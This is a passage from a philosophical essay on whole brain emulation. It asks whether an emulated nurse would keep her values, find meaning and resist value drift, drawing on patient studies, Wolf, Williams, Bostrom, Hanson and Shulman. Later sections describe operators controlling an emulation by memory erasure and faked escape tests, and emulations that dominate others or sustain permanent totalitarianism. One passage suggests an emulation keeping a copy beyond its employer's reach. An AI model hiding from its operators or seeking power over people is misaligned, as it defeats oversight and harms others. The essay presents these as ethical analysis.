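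Dunn and colleagues object that Damasio's hypothesis is very hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute almost any negative result to the signals that remain or to the "as if" loop. This is a problem for the theory, but it matters less for someone planning an emulation, who mainly wants to know whether people can lose many of these signals and still choose well, as the patients with spinal injuries and autonomic failure did.

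### Locked-in syndrome

Damage to the brainstem can leave a person fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a survey of 65 people in this condition, published by Bruno and colleagues in 2011. Seventy-two per cent said they were happy, and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 per cent were dissatisfied with their social life. Fifty-eight per cent would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia.

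The less happy answers are also evidence that values survive, since people dissatisfied with their social life presumably still want one. In a separate study, 39 patients answered questions in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of patients' disability in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013.

Such surveys miss people who are too ill or too unhappy to take part, and they measure well-being, which is only indirect evidence about values. Locked-in syndrome also removes far less sensation than movement. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain. These patients therefore show that people can keep their attachments when they can hardly act on them, but they are weaker evidence of how a brain would manage without signals from the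 body.

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume. The nurse's daughter might likewise underestimate the quality of life of an emulation that could only speak.

### A drug that reduces craving

What people want also changes when the body's signals are altered rather than lost. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Many people who took the drug to lose weight reported also losing interest in alcohol.

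Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, tested this with 48 people who drank heavily and were not trying to cut down. For nine weeks, half received weekly low-dose injections of semaglutide and half a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers knew who was getting which. Before treatment and again near the end, each person came to a laboratory stocked with their favourite drink. They could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes, then had two hours to drink as much as they liked.

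Among the 25 people with complete results from these sessions, those on semaglutide drank less, and the difference was medium to large by the usual standards. Across all 48 participants, the drug reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks people had on days they drank. It didn't significantly reduce their average drinks per day over the whole period, and they drank on just as many days. The trial was small and short, and the participants' drinking problems were only moderate.

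Evidence from other studies is encouraging but uneven. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* examined the records of 83,825 patients with obesity and found a 50 to 56 per cent lower risk of alcohol use disorder among those taking semaglutide than among those taking other weight-loss drugs. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A trial of exenatide, an older drug of the same type, found no overall reduction in drinking. Only 58 of its 127 patients finished, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*.

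Craving is a state of the brain, so any effect on craving must reach the brain, but it is uncertain how much the drug acts there directly and how much it acts through the gut. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that, in brain scans from the exenatide trial, the lower part of the striatum responded less to pictures and other reminders of alcohol. Signals from a fuller stomach might have caused that change. Hendershot and colleagues thought that the drinking pattern in their own trial might fit a feeling of fullness. No study described here reports what share of the effect takes each route.

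Either route would be a matter of cause and effect, so an accurate enough model of the brain's receptors and the gut could reproduce it. Changing the chemistry was enough to change what people wanted, as with the dopamine drugs that make some patients gamble.

But the trial is much stronger evidence about wants than about values in the fuller sense. A drinker who craves wine less may still think that Friday evenings with friends are one of the best things in life. Someone who had long wished to drink less might even say that the drug had brought their wants into line with their values.

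### Reports from people with new hearts

Some heart recipients say they have taken on their donor's tastes or temperament. The best-known is Claire Sylvia, who began to crave chicken nuggets and green peppers after receiving a heart and lungs, and later learned that these had been her donor's favourite foods. If the organs really had carried over such traits, part of a person's values would be stored outside the brain, and even a perfect brain scan would miss it.

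They don't show it. Nigrelli, Lo Monaco and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Heart Transplant Changes and Perceived Donor-Recipient Correspondences*, searched five databases in August 2026 and found only seven studies with original data. Most were small, relied on memory and had no measurements from before the operation. The results also vary enormously:

- In an Austrian study of 47 heart recipients, 79 per cent reported no change in personality, 15 per cent reported changes that they did not attribute to the donor, and 6 per cent attributed a change to the new heart.
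- In an American study, 21 of 23 heart recipients reported some change, but the way it recruited people may have attracted those with a story to tell.
- In a Taiwanese study of 20 recipients, interviews turned up similarities to donors in diet, temper and dreams, but the recipients' personality scores did not correlate significantly with the donor families' descriptions.

Nigrelli and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support any transfer of memory or personality through the heart. Even *The Role of Cells in Encoding and Storing Information*, a speculative review that takes the idea seriously, cites a study in which changes were equally common no matter which organ people had received.

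In September 2026, Wahlers, Laskowski and colleagues published a much larger German survey, *My heart will go on*. They sent a questionnaire to 1,023 heart recipients and analysed replies from about 400. Roughly a quarter agreed that they sometimes thought the new heart had changed their personality, but 39 per cent disagreed that it had had *no* influence on their personality. The wording alone seems to have made a considerable difference.

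German law keeps donors' identities secret, so many of the recipients had guessed about their donors. Of those who named a likely cause of death, 79 per cent assumed an accident, although traumatic brain injury accounts for only about 15 per cent of donor deaths in Germany. Some may have imagined a young, active donor and then noticed anything in themselves that fitted that image.

Heart recipients may also change for ordinary reasons. They have come close to death and recovered enough strength to do things they had given up, and they take drugs that can cause irritability and agitation. Researchers could separate these causes better if they questioned patients on the waiting list and again after the operation, before the patients learned anything about the donor.

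### How closely these patients resemble an emulation

People who lose much of the feedback from their bodies as adults seem to keep the values they already had, but the evidence is indirect. None of these studies asked patients to rank what mattered to them before and after they fell ill. The card game measures how well people learn which of four new decks to prefer, so it tests how people form new preferences more than whether they keep long-standing attachments. The results from spinal injury and autonomic failure are therefore more encouraging for emulation than they first appear, because they suggest that some of this learning also survives. However, the game doesn't test whether people can still form deep new attachments, such as love for a grandchild.

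Like the nurse, all of these patients grew up in bodies that sent most of the usual signals, so their cases cannot show whether a mind that never had a body could acquire human values. The patients also had living brains, so their cases are not evidence against the biological naturalists' claim that the neurons must be alive.

None of the patients lost every signal from the body at once, as an emulation without a simulated body would. The builders of an emulation therefore have good reason to give it a simulated body at the start, and to watch whether its choices change if they later remove parts of that body.

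## Would an uploaded life still have meaning?

Even if the simulated body works and the nurse's emulation wants everything she wanted, some of those wants might have lost their point. During an outbreak, the nurse once went on caring for infectious patients after the ward ran out of masks. Her emulation may admire courage as much as she did, but it can't catch a disease, and if its computer fails, someone can restore it from a backup. The nurse also spent years making sure that her daughter ate properly and got home safely. By the time the emulation first runs, the daughter may be nearly forty and no longer need that help.

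### Love, worth and engagement

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, says that meaning comes from loving people, activities or ideals that are worthy of love and engaging with them positively. Her examples include visiting a brother in hospital and staying up all night to sew a daughter's Halloween costume. People rarely do these things for their own benefit or because morality demands it, so she treats meaning as separate from both happiness and moral goodness.

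Wolf denies that feeling fulfilled is enough to make a life meaningful. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that they took pity on him and gave him a drug that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make his life a good one. Wolf disagrees, because the stone rolling still achieves nothing. She also denies that doing something worthwhile is enough. If the stone scared off vultures that would have attacked a village, but Sisyphus didn't care, his life would be no more meaningful.

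An accurate copy of the nurse would still love her daughter and her patients, provided that emulations can feel. If they can't, the emulation would do valuable work without being moved by it, which for Wolf is not enough for a meaningful life. Copying the nurse's brain would not make her daughter or her patients any less worthy of love. Engagement is the part of Wolf's account most at risk, because the emulation must be able to do something for the people it loves. It could do so if a hospital let it advise patients, but not if nobody would employ it and the daughter wouldn't take its calls.

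Wolf offers no theory of what makes something worthy of love and calls her answers on the subject tentative. Someone who sides with Taylor can drop the worthiness condition. On that view, an emulation that found its life fulfilling would have a meaningful life, and losing the chance to be brave would matter only if it minded.

### The tedium of living for ever

The most famous argument that people need to die is in the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". Its example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has stayed alive for more than three centuries by taking an elixir. She has become cold and bored, and she eventually refuses to take more and dies.

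Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that one will be alive, such as wanting coffee tomorrow morning if one is still here to drink it. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see a child grow up. His argument is roughly this:

1. Living on is worthwhile for someone only while they have categorical desires.
2. If their character stays the same, an endless life will eventually use those desires up.
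3. If their character keeps changing enough to supply new ones, the life that results will no longer be one they had reason to want.
4. So nobody has reason to want an endless life.

An emulation could reach Elina's age sooner by running faster than a human brain. At five times human speed, it would live through 300 years in 60 calendar years, and its daughter's daily phone calls would feel five days apart.

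Most critics attack premise 2. In a 1994 paper, John Martin Fischer argued that some pleasures are repeatable, meaning that people don't tire of them for good if they space them out. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a blog that summarises his argument, says that Williams overlooked these pleasures. Other critics think that some categorical desires can never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works. It also describes the suggestion that people might forget having satisfied a desire and so enjoy satisfying it again.

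Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish desires for one's own experiences from desires that concern other people. The nurse, for example, may tire of every meal and every piece of music she knows but still want the next patient to recover. She has already done much the same things on the same ward for twenty years, and she stays interested because the patients are different.

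Fischer also thinks Williams sets the standard too high. As Burley (2009) reports, Williams requires that boredom be unthinkable in an endless life, although nobody expects that of an ordinary life. The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a more modest version of Williams's conclusion, that a few people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

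That seems right about a life that one could never leave. But Elina could stop taking the elixir, and an emulation that could switch itself off would also be taking a much smaller gamble. It would need real control over when its life ended, though, because a company that kept a backup could restart an emulation that had decided it had lived long enough.

### Scarce time

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler has some sympathy with Williams but gives a different reason for thinking that people need to die. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence* he argues that it is reasonable to fear death, but that people who never died could not remain confident in the value of what they do. Valuing things involves giving some of them priority, which people have to do because they don't have time for everything. He also points out that ideas such as danger, loss and recovery get much of their meaning from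 the fact that people can die. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares his view with John Rawls's account of justice. Rawls held that questions of justice arise when goods are moderately scarce, and Scheffler similarly thinks that valuing things depends on time being scarce.

An emulation is unlikely to have an endless life, because running one would be very expensive and no computer lasts for ever. According to an article published by the IEET, people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an "immortal" life. An emulation could also choose when to end its life. The nurse's emulation might arrange to stop after sixty years, or when her daughter dies. It would then have to decide what to do with its time, as she did. A life of ten thousand years would be a harder case, because it would end but its time would hardly be scarce.

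In *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy*, Papademas (2026) tries to preempt this reply. He says his argument doesn't require anyone to abolish death completely, because the damage occurs once death stops being a fixed limit on human life and becomes a technical problem that people might solve. He thinks a life needs an ending to have the shape of a story, legacy and sacrifice depend on death, and people act because their time is short. He also thinks philosophy would lose its main subject, since Socrates described it as practice for dying.

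Papademas explains the last point, about time, with a comparison he credits to Scheffler. Guests at a party that ends at midnight dance while they can, but if the party never ended, they could always come back tomorrow. The comparison works less well if the other guests still have to go home. The daughter's graduation happens once, and a patient who is dying tonight can't wait until next year. Papademas himself says other people's mortality is a source of compassion and urgency. For a long time an emulation would live among billions of people who die, so his argument applies better to a world without death than to one long-lived nurse.

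His claim about stories is also open to dispute. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, denies that a whole life must be structured like a story, or that a story needs a temporal ending to be complete. Fischer and others suggest that a very long life could have chapters, each with its own aims. Papademas replies that this only recreates the limits that death already provides. That is a good reply to someone who wants to live for ever, but it should not worry an emulation that expects to end.

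He is more persuasive about courage. If someone can restore a mind after an accident, it loses very little by risking its life for another person. If nobody can restore it but it would otherwise live for thousands of years, it has so much to lose that it may never take the risk. An emulation could still be brave in other ways. The nurse once reported a surgeon's mistake and lost two friends over it, and her emulation could lose friends too. But she was also prepared to catch a fatal disease from a patient, and an emulation with a reliable backup can't make that sacrifice for anyone. It could delete the backup first, but doing so usually wouldn't help the patient.

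### The experience machine

Many supporters of uploading expect emulations to live in virtual worlds, which raises an older worry. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether readers would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse. He says we want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone floating in a tank is hardly any sort of person. He adds that the machine would confine us to a world that people had made up.

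People who refuse to enter an experience machine might only be showing that they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half chose to stay. His version is closer to the situation of an emulation that has already lived in a virtual world for years.

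Chalmers answers Nozick more directly in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual worlds are real because the objects in them are real patterns of data in computers and have real effects. He also argues that people in a virtual world make their own choices, whereas Nozick's machine plays out a script. They can know that their world is virtual, and they can meet other people there instead of the machine's illusory friends. He points out that city dwellers already live largely in a world that people made.

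This answer works for many of the things the nurse cares about, but not all. Chalmers accepts that only some virtual things are real examples of their kind. A virtual calculator really calculates, for example, but a virtual car isn't a car. Advice is like the calculator, so if the emulation explains an operation to a frightened patient in a virtual clinic, it has really helped. The same is true of conversation and friendship, so if the daughter puts on a headset and quarrels with the emulation, they have really quarrelled. But bandaging a simulated patient's wound heals someone only if the patient is conscious and the wound hurts.

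Wolf's account gives the same results. She says that people who want a meaningful life want it to actually be a certain way. Believing that it is that way doesn't satisfy the wish, just as feeling accompanied doesn't stop someone from being alone. So a virtual world would be a reasonable home for the emulation as long as it had other people in it.

### Doing everything, and learning it at once

An emulation would face other threats to meaning that the nurse did not, because it is a program and engineers could copy it or alter it without surgery.

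Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, explores a similar situation in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world in which technology can do all useful work better than people can, and people can alter their own minds at will. Jobs would disappear first, but many hobbies and duties would lose their practical reasons too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or study if they could load the knowledge directly. Bostrom thinks that much would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also still have some purposes, such as goals they set themselves that only their own effort would meet, or things that someone else wanted *them* in particular to do.

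The nurse took three years to learn how to find a vein in a frightened child's arm. If her emulation could load a cardiologist's knowledge in an afternoon, it would have little reason to be proud of learning it. But its patients would benefit just as much. Its work would still meet Wolf's conditions, because helping patients would be worthwhile and the emulation would care about them. People who find meaning mainly in mastering something difficult have more to lose from easy self-improvement than people who find it in looking after others.

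Bostrom's last kind of purpose suits a mother well. On a Sunday evening, the daughter wants to talk to her mother, so a machine that is better at conversation can't take over that job, though another copy of the emulation could.

If the nurse had to choose between an extra shift and her daughter's school concert, she could give up the pay, and her daughter would know it. The emulation could run two copies and send one to each, so it could attend the concert without giving up the shift. Scheffler's argument about limited time therefore applies to copying at least as much as to immortality, since even someone who will die next week wouldn't have to choose if they could copy themselves. An emulation that disliked this could refuse to copy itself, at least while it controlled the software.

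If a thousand copies were running, each would remember sitting up with the daughter when she had a fever at age four. Whether any of them actually did depends on whether an emulation is the same person as the original. Rivalry over the daughter would also be far worse than between the nurse and one emulation, since most of the copies could not be part of her life. After the copying, new ties would belong to whichever copy formed them. If copy 212 befriended a lonely patient, copy 213 would not share that friendship, though it would probably have liked the patient too.

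### Editing one's own feelings

An emulation could alter itself at any time to make its life feel meaningful, as the gods' drug does for Sisyphus in Taylor's version of the myth. Wolf can think of only two ways the drug might work. Either it makes Sisyphus see something in stone rolling that isn't there, or it makes him too dull to notice how futile the task is. She thinks either would leave him worse off in at least one respect, even though he feels better.

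Editing out boredom, as Moravec expected his patient to do, would deal with Williams's worry about tedium, but in some cases it would act like Sisyphus's drug. Suppose a company leased the nurse's emulation to sort invoices all day and adjusted it until it found invoices thrilling. Wolf would say that its life had little meaning, however happy it was. But suppose the emulation reduced the irritability that made it snap at junior staff. It would not be deceiving itself, because the staff deserved its patience all along. So on Wolf's view, whether an edit makes a life less meaningful depends on whether the things the emulation comes to care about deserve that care.

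Even a good edit can leave some doubt about whose achievement the result is. The nurse has never managed to forgive her brother, but her emulation could delete its anger instantly and write to him that afternoon. He might be delighted, but he might also feel that his sister had to forgive him herself, and that a technician had merely removed the need. People already use medicines and therapy to help with anger, and few of us think that this makes a reconciliation false. The difference may be that these people still have work to do afterwards. If the emulation deleted its anger and then spent months getting to know its brother again, the friendship would be its own in any sense that most people care about.

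### What people think of uploading

Researchers have asked the public about uploading, though mostly about whether it is morally acceptable. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, analysed answers from 1,007 people recruited online. Participants read a version of the gradual-replacement story, in which tiny robots replace a scientist's nerve cells and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants rated his decision on nine questions, which gave an approval score from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about life after death and how meaningful their own lives felt.

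| Belief about life after death | Number of people | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is some form of it | 340 | 3.91 |

People also approved less if they felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. A sense of purpose and a feeling that one's life made sense had even weaker links with approval, and these disappeared once the researchers took mattering into account. The link with mattering held among believers, unbelievers and people who weren't sure.

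Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who feel that they matter may have less use for a technological afterlife because they already expect to leave something behind. Or they may think that uploading violates the natural order. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it measured everything at one time and the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. The scientist's body also dies in the story, so some participants may have been judging suicide. However, in an earlier study with the same story, other influences on approval remained just as strong after the researchers controlled for attitudes to suicide.

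That earlier study, from 2018, found that people approved of uploading more if they were more anxious about death or knew more science fiction. Religious people approved less in the United States but not in Finland. Later work linked approval to Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Laakasuo and colleagues also summarise a 2020 experiment by Vail and colleagues, in which the idea of extending life by natural means reduced atheists' fear of death, while the idea of an immortal soul did not.

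These results help predict who would welcome uploading, but they are not evidence about whether an uploaded life would be meaningful. Someone may approve because they fear death, or disapprove because they think only God should decide when people die. Neither reason has much to do with what the scientist does inside the computer. Even if he was wrong to upload himself, he might still live a meaningful life there, just as a man who wrongs his family by leaving them to paint may still paint very well.

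## Would an emulation keep its values over time?

If the scan of the nurse and the update rules that determine how her emulation learns were both perfect, copying errors would cause no drift. The emulation's values would still change, as the nurse's would have, but only unwelcome changes would count as value drift. Few people want exactly the same things at sixty as at thirty, and most don't regard the difference as a loss. An emulation would face some causes of drift that people already face and several that they don't. Nobody has an emulation to observe, so this section relies on argument and forecasts.

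### A strange place and a faster clock

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed forecast of such a life. He expects emulations' lives to differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of our farming and foraging ancestors. In his summary of the book, he writes that emulations "reject many of the values we hold dear". He thinks they would return to something like the values of farming societies, with more respect for rank and more careful planning. Nobody would have to tamper with them to cause this. The nurse's emulation would pick up the values of its new society as people who move to a new country pick up its habits, although its surroundings would be much stranger than theirs.

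It might also live there for a very long time. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview published by MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson expects emulations to run typically at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an emulation would live through a century in about five weeks. If the daughter rang every evening, it would wait nearly three years between calls. For each year it experienced, its love might fade no faster than a living mother's would during a long separation, but the daughter could find it greatly changed by the end of her summer holiday. If its employer allowed it to run at her speed, the emulation could avoid most of this.

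### Small edits that add up

An emulation that can edit its own software might approve every step of a change that it would have rejected as a whole. Suppose patients' deaths distress the nurse's emulation so much that it turns the feeling down by a tenth. The new version minds death a little less, so it also minds a little less about becoming hardened. If it turns the feeling down by a tenth of what remains each year, after ten edits it feels about 35 per cent of the original distress (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The nurse would never have agreed to such a large reduction all at once.

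The emulation could protect its values by checking each edit against its original feelings instead of its latest ones, but competition might make that hard. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that some alterations might raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or a change of values. If emulations that refused such alterations could no longer earn enough to keep running, most of those left would have accepted the risk.

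### The company that runs the computer

The edits might also be someone else's idea. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation named Emma. The company averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts the result until it thinks coherently, so Emma isn't a copy of any one person. But the company's methods would work just as well on an emulation of the nurse.

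When Emma makes a choice that OpenMind dislikes, its engineers erase her memory, change her settings and test her again. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she would do. They find that she does many kinds of office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday, so they can keep returning her to that state. Finally, they give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

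The operator could change what the nurse's emulation cared about in practice without editing anything. If the hospital restored the emulation every few hours to its state on the first morning after a holiday, it would never reach the evening, when it rings its daughter. A living nurse who disliked her job could resign, but an emulation might not remember wanting to resign.

### Power over other people

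*3. Uploading*, an online essay on the ethics of digital minds, argues that nobody should trust even a decent person's emulation with superhuman abilities. An emulation that could copy itself, speed itself up and improve its own mind might come to dominate everyone else. The essay notes that very few autocrats have ruled for the good of their people, though it adds that autocrats may be a biased sample of humanity. It also argues that a virtual palace with virtual servants probably wouldn't keep such an emulation happy, because people who want power usually want it over other people.

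Some of the harm would happen without any drift in values. The nurse's colleague gives to the hospice only for her reputation. If her emulation became powerful enough to ignore what people thought of it, it might behave much worse with exactly the same values. Power could also change its values, because people tend to stop contradicting those who can hurt them. An emulation could make this worse by taking advice only from copies of itself.

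### Selection among copies

A population's values can change even if every emulation in it keeps its own. Shulman reports that Nick Bostrom, in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future. Evolution favours whatever leads to more copies, and a sense of humour takes computing time, which costs money even if humour doesn't help an emulation earn a living.

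A small invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose that 1 per cent of emulations will work without ever stopping, while the other 99 per cent insist on having their evenings off. In each round of copying, employers make 10 per cent more copies of the ceaseless workers than of the others. After n rounds,

share of ceaseless workers = (0.01 × 1.1ⁿ) / (0.01 × 1.1ⁿ + 0.99)

| Rounds of copying | Share of ceaseless workers |
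|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 25 | 9.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 75 | 92.8% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The ceaseless workers become a majority of the population after 49 rounds of copying, which would take less than a year if employers made new copies once a week. No emulation has changed its mind. Copies of the nurse still insist on ringing their daughter in the evening, but they make up a shrinking share of the population.

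Choosing more carefully whom to scan helps less than one might expect. If only one emulation in 10,000 started as a ceaseless worker, such workers would still make up more than half the population after 97 rounds. Reducing their advantage helps more. If employers copied them only 1 per cent more often than others, reaching half the population from the original starting share would take 462 rounds. A law that allowed every emulation the same number of copies would stop the process if people obeyed it.

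Much of the selection might happen before the first round. Hanson told MIT IDE that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans. In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people they could find. If employers did this, the population would start at the bottom of the table.

### Superorganisms

Shulman thinks selection would most favour emulations that are willing to die for their group. He calls a group of related emulations with this trait a superorganism. He argues that as long as an emulation earns more than it costs to run on a computer, employers can profit by making another copy, so they keep copying until wages fall to roughly that cost. Even a modest advantage then lets one line of copies outbid the others for computers.

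Superorganisms could have a large advantage because their members would accept being deleted, whereas an emulation that valued its own survival would try to escape. A superorganism's managers could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy of it for a short task, delete the copy, and start the next task with a new one. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The managers could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

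Some people's existing views might lead them to accept such a life. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival may think that being deleted and replaced with last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a day. A soldier who would die for her country might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her projects. The nurse kept caring for infectious patients after the masks ran out, so she might be an excellent recruit. Selection would then spread one of her best values but leave little room for the others.

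Hanson replies sceptically in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are difficult to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge again, so a superorganism that kept returning to a single version would innovate slowly. He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. For instance, an emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay for itself.

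This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. But the problem in the table remains because, as Hanson accepts, such contracts would also select to some extent for people who agree to them peacefully. The nurse might refuse, since she would want to be there for her daughter no matter how bad the copy's finances were.

### Hanson's more favourable view

Hanson expects most emulations to be "spurs", which last only a few hours before they end or retire, and he expects wages to barely cover the cost of existing. Many readers find this horrifying, but he does not present it as a catastrophe. In a reply on Econlib, he stresses that he writes as an expert on facts and not on values. In *Choices*, a chapter of his book, he writes that whether such a world would be good or bad depends on how one judges it. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book in *The Age of Em*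 (2016), interprets the scenario as one in which most emulations are fairly comfortable.

Hanson has also argued that sharing a good system of law matters more than sharing values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for friends, low prices and protection from thieves, and would care much less about how its people answered a survey on values. He thinks living people could prosper alongside emulations that respected property, however odd the emulations' tastes became.

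That is a reasonable way to choose neighbours, and the nurse's daughter might well be safe and prosperous in such a world. But the nurse had hoped that her emulation would go on loving her daughter, and a society of law-abiding strangers would not fulfil that hope.

### Backups and error correction

There are also reasons to expect emulations to be unusually stable. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could "lock in" some values, making them extremely hard to dislodge. People could preserve detailed descriptions of those values perfectly and build institutions that would probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The threats to a lasting regime that the paper discusses include foreign intervention, internal rebellion,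 and the ageing and death of the people in charge. Like AGI, an emulation is software, so it need not age, and its owner could keep exact backups.

Keeping several backups can make lasting errors in a saved emulation very rare. Suppose the emulation takes up one petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. A single copy would pick up about 120,000 errors a day. If the owner keeps several copies, compares them every day and corrects each bit by majority vote, an error survives only when most of the copies have an error in the same bit on the same day.

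| Copies kept | Chance of an uncorrected error, per bit per day | Average time between errors in the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Less than a second |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10⁻²² | About 500 years |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻³² | About 10 trillion years |

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently, so the owner would have to keep them far apart and replace worn-out machines. Fires, wars and bankruptcies would be much greater threats than stray errors.

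However, this protects only the saved file. A running emulation changes because it learns, and engineers can't use error correction to judge whether the nurse would have welcomed a particular change. If her values were stored separately, engineers could protect them and let the rest of her mind develop. Hanson doubts that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a large mind, and the brain evidence supports him, since learned values, drives and the dopamine signal involve many regions. So the only sure way to restore the nurse's values exactly is to restore the whole emulation to an earlier state.

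Shulman describes how a government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one saved emulation, and replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before its loyalties had time to shift. It might even have an official to watch every resident. He notes that such a system could defend a liberal democratic constitution or enforce a treaty between countries that distrusted each other. It could also maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", because nobody in the government would ever grow old or develop doubts.

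### What resetting would cost the nurse

Suppose the nurse's emulation arranges to be reset to its first-day state every Monday. When the daughter has a baby, the emulation learns about it on Monday and is overjoyed. By Sunday it has begun to know the child, but the next day it has to hear the news again. Unlike a frozen emulation, it can learn, but it is no better at forming a lasting attachment.

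Resetting the emulation would preserve everything the nurse cared about on the day of the scan, but it would go against some of those values. She believed she ought to forgive her brother, and an emulation that lost each week's progress might never manage to. Many people also value becoming wiser or kinder, which requires them to change.

A less drastic method would be to let the emulation develop and occasionally wake a saved copy from the first day to judge the result. The saved copy would probably be delighted about the grandchild and the reconciliation. If the emulation had lost its faith, the copy might be appalled, and the emulation might reply that it had had ten more years to think about the matter. It isn't obvious which of them should decide, because most people wouldn't give their twenty-year-old selves a veto over their lives, but they also wouldn't trust a version of themselves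 that a company had edited.

How the change came about may matter more than its size. If the emulation lost its faith after years of reading and argument, the nurse might have accepted that as a risk of thinking honestly. She would have had far more reason to object if its employer had turned off its habit of prayer to save computing time. A saved copy could help uncover the second kind of change, even if the copy had no right to forbid the first. The emulation would need to keep that copy where its employer couldn't reach it.

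### Shaping an emulation on purpose

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "emulation modulation", which means adjusting an emulation's motives with digital equivalents of drugs or other changes to its software. Someone might use it to keep an emulation's values from drifting, or to make the emulation kinder than the person it came from. Engineers could apply a simulated drug to a single group of cells and reverse the effect exactly, which no doctor can do. But they would still need to know what to change, and the patients who began gambling while taking dopamine agonists show how hard that can be. Shulman expects that most experiments of this kind would leave emulations impaired or mentally ill.

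Even a successful method might be wrong to use. Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her and putting her to work without fair pay. They don't claim that her case is typical or that ethical alternatives are impossible. Their argument also doesn't require certainty that emulations are conscious. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's would be serious, given how many copies the company runs and for how long.

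Bradley and Saad reject two defences that OpenMind might offer. The first is that the company could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering. They reply that a thief can't excuse a theft by pointing to earlier favours, and that happiness for a later copy does nothing for one the company has already deleted. The second is that a rival would treat emulations worse if it built them first. They reply that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would together create the race they feared.

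Engineering Emma's consent doesn't solve the problem either. She can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent, she can't give informed consent while the company is deceiving her, and agreeing at one stage doesn't guarantee that she will agree at the next. The nurse is in a better position because she exists before her emulation. She could read a description of a proposed change and sign a form. But if the emulation is a different person, as Goldwater's argument implies, her signature may count for little more than a mother's signature for her adult daughter.

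Emma's aversion to reflecting on her values would make her more predictable, but someone like the nurse would especially want to carry over convictions held on reflection. An emulation that could never re-examine its belief that patients deserve the truth would hold that belief in a poorer way than the nurse did.

### One person's values and everyone's

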